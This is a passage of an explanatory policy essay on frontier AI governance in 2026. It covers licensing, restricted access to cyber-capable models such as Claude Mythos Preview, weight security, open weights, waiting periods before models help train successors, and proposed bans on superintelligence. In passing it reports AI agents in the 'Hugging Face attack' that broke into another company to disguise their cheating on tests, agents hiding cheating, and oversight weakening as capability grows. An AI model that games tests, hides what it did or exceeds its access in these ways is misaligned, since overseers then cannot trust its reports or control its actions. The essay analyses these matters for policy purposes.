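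Caution can also harm people, though they are harder to count. Congress tightened drug approval rules after thalidomide, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the new law had more than halved the number of new medicines reaching the market. Other researchers disputed how much of the decline the law had caused, but some patients surely went without useful treatments.

For most AI models, safety tests are too weak and the benefits too large to justify making developers prove safety before release. Agencies can already reliably check things such as whether a company protects its model weights, runs its monitors and can shut a model down quickly. Licences for the largest developers could be based on those checks now, and Congress could also require models to pass tests for dangerous abilities once evaluators have shown that those tests predict real harm.

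## Who should have access to the most capable models?

Most AI models can safely be available to anyone. For the few most capable, there is a good case for limiting the most dangerous skills to approved users and keeping the weights secret. Other developers will probably still catch up within months rather than years, so these restrictions are useful only if people use the delay to repair weaknesses. In the largest attempt so far, AI has found flaws much faster than people have fixed them.

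### Three kinds of access

Customers use a model through a service, such as a website or app, while its weights stay on servers the developer controls. Others may have their own copies of the weights, and the developer's staff may use unreleased models or versions with fewer safeguards.

| Access | What it allows | What the developer can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Through a service | Sending requests, within the developer's limits | Block requests, close the account, or repair or withdraw the model |
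| Holding the weights | Running, retraining and copying the model in private | Almost nothing, once someone else has a copy |
| Inside the developer | Using new models early, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Limit permissions, monitor the work and stop it |

The risks of customer access, access to the weights, and access inside the developer all grow with capability. A more capable model can do more of a harmful project by itself, so a customer needs less skill to misuse it. Anyone who gets the weights gets all of the model's skills at once and can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Inside the developer, a new model has skills that no outsider has tested yet, and it may already be helping to build the next model.

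Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A court could order a website to delete its copy, but that wouldn't affect the copies on other people's computers. Toh and Jain point out that testing the original model also reveals little about modified versions. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed the safety training from a Llama model with 70 billion weights for less than $200.

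Giving the weights only to approved people is also risky. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA weights with researchers who applied for them. About a week later, a copy was circulating on the public internet.

### How developers control use

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to more people in steps and checks for problems between them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months. It could have withheld the next version at any step, although it couldn't take back those it had already published.

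Developers can also check customers' identities and let only approved users do sensitive work. Some monitor use as well. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, because some attackers spread an attack over many requests that each look harmless. This reduces privacy, including for business customers with confidential data.

Vetting becomes less reliable as a programme grows. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance each year that an employee or intruder misuses its account. The chance of at least one case among n organisations is:

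1 − 0.999^n

If each organisation with access independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model, the chance that at least one does is about 5% for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. A large access programme should therefore expect some misuse and put more effort into catching it quickly. The programme can close a misused account, which is a big advantage over sharing the weights.

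### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

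Anthropic did not yet have safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from using these skills, and it expected other developers to build similar models soon, so it set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

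In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a single major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Some scepticism was reasonable, because an exclusive, supposedly dangerous model is also good publicity. But outside evidence supported the claims about its ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Simon Willison, a software developer with no stake in the launch partners' success, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

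The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. A bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. By October, the project had helped find more than 100,000 flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

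### Why have people fixed so few of the flaws?

Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It reports flaws to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, and lists them in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck analysed the ledger as it stood on November 2. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

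| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this figure with Anthropic's own and found that it understates the repairs. Anthropic's public dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, which is about 12% of the 5,087 Anthropic had reported. The ledger also leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make privately to their own software. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone.

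Even 12% is low, mainly because people still have to check each flaw, write a repair and test it. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Projects can now ask for unreviewed reports, which arrive sooner but which maintainers must check themselves.

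The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were low severity. Anthropic's dashboard shows a much higher accuracy rate, 94.2%, but that covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. The rate also counts real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

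VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated.

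When Anthropic (2026) launched a wider security programme in October, it acknowledged that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The evidence for Glasswing is strongest at large companies that can repair their own code, and weakest where volunteers do the work.

### From restricted models to restricted skills

The general public got a similar model only nine weeks later. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed for approved users. When Fable 5's safeguards detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

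This approach gives the public most of a model's benefits, but it works only if the safeguards hold. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, and didn't find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

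OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI describes as "identity and trust-based".

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Security teams, for one of three levels of access | Security professionals and organisations |
| What approved users get | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks on security work | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals; a smaller group can also use the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber |
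| Limits that remain | Public models block most security work | Safeguards against requests that could support real-world harm |

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up the three levels on October 6, and members of Project Glasswing are moving into one called Specialized Access. OpenAI's most permissive model was in limited preview in the spring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*. IT Brief New Zealand reported that individual users of such models must turn on stronger account security, while organisations can confirm that their login systems resist phishing. These rules matter because anyone who takes over an approved account bypasses the vetting.

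The US government also influences who gets access. When it began to lift the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, it first allowed Mythos 5 only for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Under the terms for ending the restrictions, described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The government can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

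At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June before releasing it to the public. Sam Altman said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

### How well can companies protect the weights?

Safeguards on a service don't help if someone steals the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attack that each should probably stop:

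| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
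| SL5 | A top state agency on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The right security level depends on what the weights are worth to an attacker. A government that would otherwise spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training would save money by spending $10 million to steal them. RAND thought that reaching SL5, the highest of its five security levels, would take years and require help from national security agencies. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

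Some defences take advantage of a model's size. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. A thief could copy them in about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying would take about 93 days, giving security staff far more time to notice the theft. The limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive, so companies need physical security too.

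In October 2026, researchers at the startup Cathedral said their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, eSecurity Planet reported. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the company's rules for security researchers, which Cathedral denied.

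On October 9, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

Neither event shows that a thief could have taken the weights, since a company can guard them much more closely than its salary records. But stolen messages could help an attacker work out which employees to target. What the engineer is accused of, if true, would be an example of the insider threat that begins at SL3 on RAND's scale.

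### Access inside the developer

An employee who needs to use a model rarely needs to copy its weights, so a company can separate the two permissions and require two people to approve any copying. It can give only named projects access to versions without safeguards, and end that access when each project finishes. Agents need limits too, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

Strict internal rules can also hinder safety research, because researchers often need a model without safeguards to learn what it would do if the safeguards failed. A company that makes such access too difficult may protect the model better but understand less about how it behaves.

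The US government's June order restricted access by nationality, including for Anthropic's own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. But nationality is a poor guide to trustworthiness, since citizens can steal weights too. Excluding foreign researchers could also remove people who know how to make a model safer. Background checks and limits based on each person's job would address the risk more directly.

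### Should developers publish their weights?

The case for open-weight models is strong at most levels of capability. Outside researchers can study a model's inner workings and repeat one another's experiments without the developer's permission. Hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to an outside company, and startups can build on it without depending on a competitor. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it to their needs.

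Independence matters to governments too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that found public cloud computing sites in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the chips used for AI. The other countries can't easily train a large model, but they can adapt a small one published by others. When the US government cut off access to Anthropic's models in June, some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

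Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a good alternative pushes people towards unmonitored tools and foreign suppliers. One piece of evidence is a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. This shows that some staff get around workplace bans, but most people who do so want a convenient chatbot, so the survey is weak evidence of whether criminals could easily replace a restricted frontier model.

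Gomes also notes that researchers have removed safeguards from closed models whose developers let customers retrain them, in one case for less than $0.20. This is a good reason to monitor retraining services, but it doesn't make open and closed models equally risky. As Toh and Jain point out, a company that hosts a model can detect the attack and cut off the customer.

In 2024, a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to act if capabilities grew. Mythos Preview is a reason to revisit that conclusion. If a model can find serious flaws in every major operating system, its developer should not publish the weights until defences have caught up. Auditors can still study such a model under controlled access, though they would depend on the developer's cooperation.

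Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Small models for learning would be open to everyone, including anonymous users. Users of more capable models for research and business would have to provide more identification as the models' capabilities increased. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models. Their use would be recorded, and nobody could download the weights.

A regulator would judge each system by its capability, autonomy, intended field, purpose and safety record. The worst result would decide the tier, so a company couldn't get easy access to a powerful agent by calling it a teaching tool. But the top tier is too broad, because limiting access to vetted organisations would prevent many harmless uses. Fable 5 showed that a company can offer a frontier model to the public while restricting a few of its skills.

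### How much time can a restriction buy?

A restriction on one company's model loses much of its value when someone else releases a similar model without safeguards. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and in January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months.

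Maintainers had fixed 629 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported by November 2, or roughly 90 a month since the launch of Project Glasswing. The table applies that pace to each estimate, starting from April 7:

| Estimate | When others catch up | Open-source flaws fixed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month gap | July 2026 | About 270 |
| Seven-month gap | November 2026 | About 630 |
| Anthropic's forecast | December 2026 to June 2027 | About 720 to 1,260 |

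The shortest estimate seems to have been too pessimistic for Mythos Preview. At the end of June, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that China was still only "moving closer" to having a competitor, although its open-weight models rivalled Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch's estimates measure general ability, so the gap in hacking could be wider or narrower. Rivals can narrow the gap by stealing weights or by training their own models on a restricted model's answers, which Anthropic's safeguards are meant to block.

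At 90 fixes a month, maintainers would need about four years to repair the 4,458 reported flaws that remained in November. Some of those reports are false alarms, and AI may speed up the repairs. Defenders also don't have to fix everything in time, because a flaw in software that runs power stations matters far more than one in an obscure game. But having more people check and repair the most important flaws would probably do more good than a few more months of secrecy.

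### Who loses when access is tiered?

Restricting access to the most capable models hurts small organisations most. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. In June, about 200 organisations had access through its Glasswing programme, at most about 0.1% of that number. A small hospital without access benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it gets no help with its own software, and attackers may turn to it once larger targets become harder to break into.

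Independent researchers may be excluded because they have no employer to vouch for them. Biologists and security professionals lose time when safeguards wrongly flag their work as an attack. The US government can also withdraw access from people outside the United States for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

A company that chooses who can use a model first also decides which businesses get an advantage. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among Glasswing's launch partners, and all four had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. They were sensible choices because so many people depend on their products, but their smaller competitors had to wait. Such decisions could give a few companies a great deal of power over the rest of the economy.

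Developers could grant access more fairly by publishing their criteria, setting a deadline for decisions and giving rejected applicants a reason and a way to appeal. National cybersecurity agencies and universities could vouch for small organisations and independent researchers. Developers could also pay for fixing security flaws as well as finding them. Anthropic offered $100 million in free use of its model, but its initial donations to open-source security groups came to only $4 million.

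## Should development be slowed or stopped?

The best time to slow AI development is when a company starts using a new model to build the next one. Making companies wait two or three months then would be a small burden, but published modelling suggests it would delay the most powerful systems by only a few months. A longer halt would give researchers more time to make those systems safe, but it would be hard to justify unless China slowed down too. A permanent ban on superintelligence would need a clearer definition of what it forbids.

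### Who wants what

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wants companies to keep developing AI under light rules. He would rely on product liability law, which lets people sue over defective products, instead of a system of approvals (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Sacks said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Trump treats AI as a race with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

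Dario Amodei and Sam Altman favour pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without a complete halt. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit superintelligence permanently. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to prohibit it at least until the science of AI is far more advanced. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the project would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

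### From the 2023 pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023, Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and others signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, but no government did. Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton later signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both the letter and the statement.

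Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research but less convincing about laws and security, since legislators didn't need a dangerous model to start writing rules. But Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI law more than three years after the letter, so extra time doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

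The next big letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the industry. Published on July 28, 2026, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the next day. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

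The letter asked for the means to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, as saying that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. For these signatories, pacing means limiting a future acceleration, which is much less than the public might expect from a call to slow down.

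Amodei went further in September and argued that companies should slow down now. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress for companies in democracies, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

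### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Three cover risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is pacing the frontier more generally.

Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. The developer could still test the model, and the rule itself would not stop it from selling the model.

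Amodei chose a waiting period because AI already does a lot of routine work for developers, such as writing code to filter training data, and a ban on all such help would be impractical. But models might one day build their own successors with no human involvement or understanding, and he thinks any company that allowed this would be acting dangerously. A waiting period is a middle course between a total ban and full automation, and gives people a chance to find a model's faults before the model can affect its successor.

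Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace and satisfy investors. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if its safety work was not ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

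A waiting period needs a clear starting point, or a developer could claim that it began months ago. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. Any change to the weights would change the hash, and the new version would need its own waiting period. Until that period ended, staff could use that version only for safety testing, though they could continue to train it. An auditor could approve early use in an emergency, for example if the new model could counter one that was already causing damage.

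Developers might also try to avoid the rule by improving a model in small steps, each too small to count. The same proposal deals with this by comparing each version with the last model that completed a wait, so that small improvements add up. Someone would still have to decide how much improvement was enough to require another wait, and the capability tests they would rely on are imperfect.

### How much time would a wait buy?

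Suppose a company takes four months to develop each generation of models, so it produces three a year. If it did nothing during a 90-day wait for each generation, it would take seven months per generation and produce about 1.7 a year.

But the company would keep working with its previous model. Let s be the speed of research with the old model as a fraction of its speed with the new one. The time per generation in months, T, is then:

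T = 4 + 3 × (1 − s)

If research with the old model runs at 80% of full speed, a generation takes 4.6 months and the company still produces 2.6 a year. The wait adds 18 days to each generation instead of 90. If the new model is so much better that research with the old one runs at only 30% of full speed, a generation takes 6.1 months and the company produces about two a year. The rule therefore slows a company most when its models are contributing most to their successors, which is when a slowdown is most useful. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

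Two analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the total delay. Eli Lifland (2026) estimates the delay to the automation of AI research and of office work in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Length of each wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
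|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the company has to wait again with each new AI model. The two sets of estimates support each other less than they seem to because both rely on the same model. Lifland says his estimates are highly uncertain, and he generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

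These results fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Postponing one training run achieves even less. Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. That estimate is probably slightly too low.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85 km/h, and the driver needs to stop. If there were six more generations of AI before a critical level of capability, waiting 14 days at each would add at most 84 days. Waiting 90 days at each would add about 18 months, but only if all other research stopped during each wait.

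Lifland would add a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Amodei's approach targets danger more directly, but it depends on judgements about risk that experts can't yet make reliably. A cap would need less judgement because inspectors could measure a company's use of computing power, but it would also hold back harmless research.

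### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and introduced it on September 23. Their announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

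| Part of the bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Ban | Forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence |
| Pause | Stop work at once on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations |
| New department | Create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of expert advisers |
| Approvals | Require a charter to build or sell advanced AI, a plan before development and final approval before public release |
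| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for people, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Foreign policy | Commit the United States to seek a worldwide ban |

A "corporate death penalty" usually means forcing a company to dissolve. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

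*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but political opposition delayed the Senate's confirmation of its first director until July 2013. Senators could prolong the pause by delaying appointments, and a president could shorten it by rushing out weak rules. A fixed time limit that Congress could extend would be harder to manipulate.

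The compute threshold would also become less effective during a long pause if algorithms kept improving, so the bill would work better if the department could lower the threshold.

AI company employees who have endorsed the bill include an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump could still veto it. Some people who worry about superintelligence also have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

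### Could the ban cover existing models?

The sponsors' early summary defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. GPT-6 Astra might already meet that definition, since it may match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

The version introduced on September 23 is stricter. As Stan describes it, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Whether any existing model does so depends on which humans a court uses for comparison. The best models arguably already beat an average adult at most mental tasks that can be written down. They don't yet beat leading experts at most of their work, and METR found that models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement.

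The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No known model can do this. Nobody could safely test for this ability directly, so regulators would have to infer it from other abilities, such as hacking and evading monitors.

Another clause may apply more easily to existing models and, read literally, could outlaw some that millions of people use. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in July, and Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon.

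Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and has praised the technology's potential in medicine, so the sponsors probably don't intend such a broad ban. They could fix the problem by having the bill compare systems with leading experts and name the tests that would decide whether a system is banned. Precursor abilities could trigger a review instead of a ban. Because the bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years, developers need to know in advance which systems are illegal.

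### The case for a full stop

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case for prohibition in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument starts from training, which rewards useful behaviour but doesn't let developers choose what goals a system will have once it is far more capable. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People then invented sweeteners that provide almost no energy.

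A superintelligence with strange goals might destroy people without hating them, because it had other uses for the land, energy and materials they need to live. Developers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone who could learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement to stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

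The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the first part of this argument. OpenAI wanted agents that solved hacking problems but got agents that broke into another company to make their cheating look honest. But the agents were pursuing a test score, which is very different from a lasting plan to take over the world. Anthropic's finding that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives also makes it less certain that a superintelligence would have goals wholly unlike people's.

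Amodei rejects a general pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build AI safely. The danger from authoritarian states is a good reason for democracies not to stop alone, but it doesn't count against a joint halt that everyone could verify. The loss of benefits counts against any delay, including the one he proposes. His case therefore depends mainly on whether developers can learn to build superintelligence safely while continuing to build more capable models.

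Amodei thinks today's models provide a lot of evidence about what goes wrong in training. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that fixes which work on weak systems will still work on a system strong enough to defeat its overseers. Engels and colleagues found in experiments that oversight became less reliable as the capability gap between overseer and system grew, which partly supports this doubt. Lifland expects that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower progress.

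Nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe or that it would kill everyone. The evidence supports slowing down enough to find out more, and being ready to stop if alignment research fails to keep up. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise would mean more if the company said what evidence would convince it, especially since in February it dropped its earlier commitments to pause.

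### Time helps only if people use it

Safety researchers can now study models that hack, cheat and sometimes hide what they are doing. The question is how much researchers could learn in a few extra months.

The formula from Engels and colleagues for how long people keep control can be used to estimate roughly what a short wait would achieve. If each four-month generation carries a 10% chance of losing control, the chance that people still have control falls to half after about 26 months. If a wait lengthens each generation to 4.6 months and changes nothing else, this takes about 30 months. If testers also use the wait to find and fix enough faults to cut the chance of losing control to 5%, it takes about 62 months. These figures are invented, but they show why a short wait could be worthwhile even though it hardly delays superintelligence.

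Anthropic says it used its training delay to move more people to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number alone is a poor measure of risk, since one serious weakness can matter more than thousands of minor ones, but it suggests the company had plenty of useful work to do.

Governments need much longer than a four-month delay would give them. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers might not begin their first assessments until 18 months after the bill became law. Slowing down to let institutions catch up would therefore take a longer delay, unless governments passed simpler rules first.

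### Would rivals slow down too?

Axios describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would do best if it raced while the other slowed down, so both race. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. The release cites a similar statement from Amodei in February.

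Sacks asks why the companies need the government to slow them down, since nobody is stopping them from doing it themselves (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He is right that a single company can slow itself, and Anthropic has done so. But Anthropic chose a much shorter wait than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

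A US law could bind American companies but not Chinese ones. If Chinese models still trail American ones by about seven months, as Epoch AI estimated in January, a delay of about four months would use up more than half of that lead, and a unilateral pause of a year or more would probably put China ahead. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards is riskier, since China could use the talks to catch up. He sees an early pause as a way to show China that the United States is serious.

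### Delayed benefits and sudden jumps

Slowing AI could lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If, for illustration, AI-designed treatments would eventually save a million lives a year, delaying them by four months would lead to about 333,000 deaths. On average, the delay would still save more lives than were lost if it cut more than about 0.004 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people.

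That is a very small reduction, but this kind of calculation can justify almost any delay if someone assumes a large enough disaster. It should persuade only people with some evidence that the delay would make the disaster less likely. A waiting period would harm patients less than a pause on training or release, because hospitals and drug companies could use a new model while its developer waited to use it for AI research.

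A pause can also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends, because chipmakers would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving algorithms in the meantime. AI researchers call this an "overhang". If a company's hardware doubled during a one-year pause and algorithms became six times more efficient, its next training run could be equivalent to one with 12 times as much compute. Safety staff would then have to deal with several generations of progress at once.

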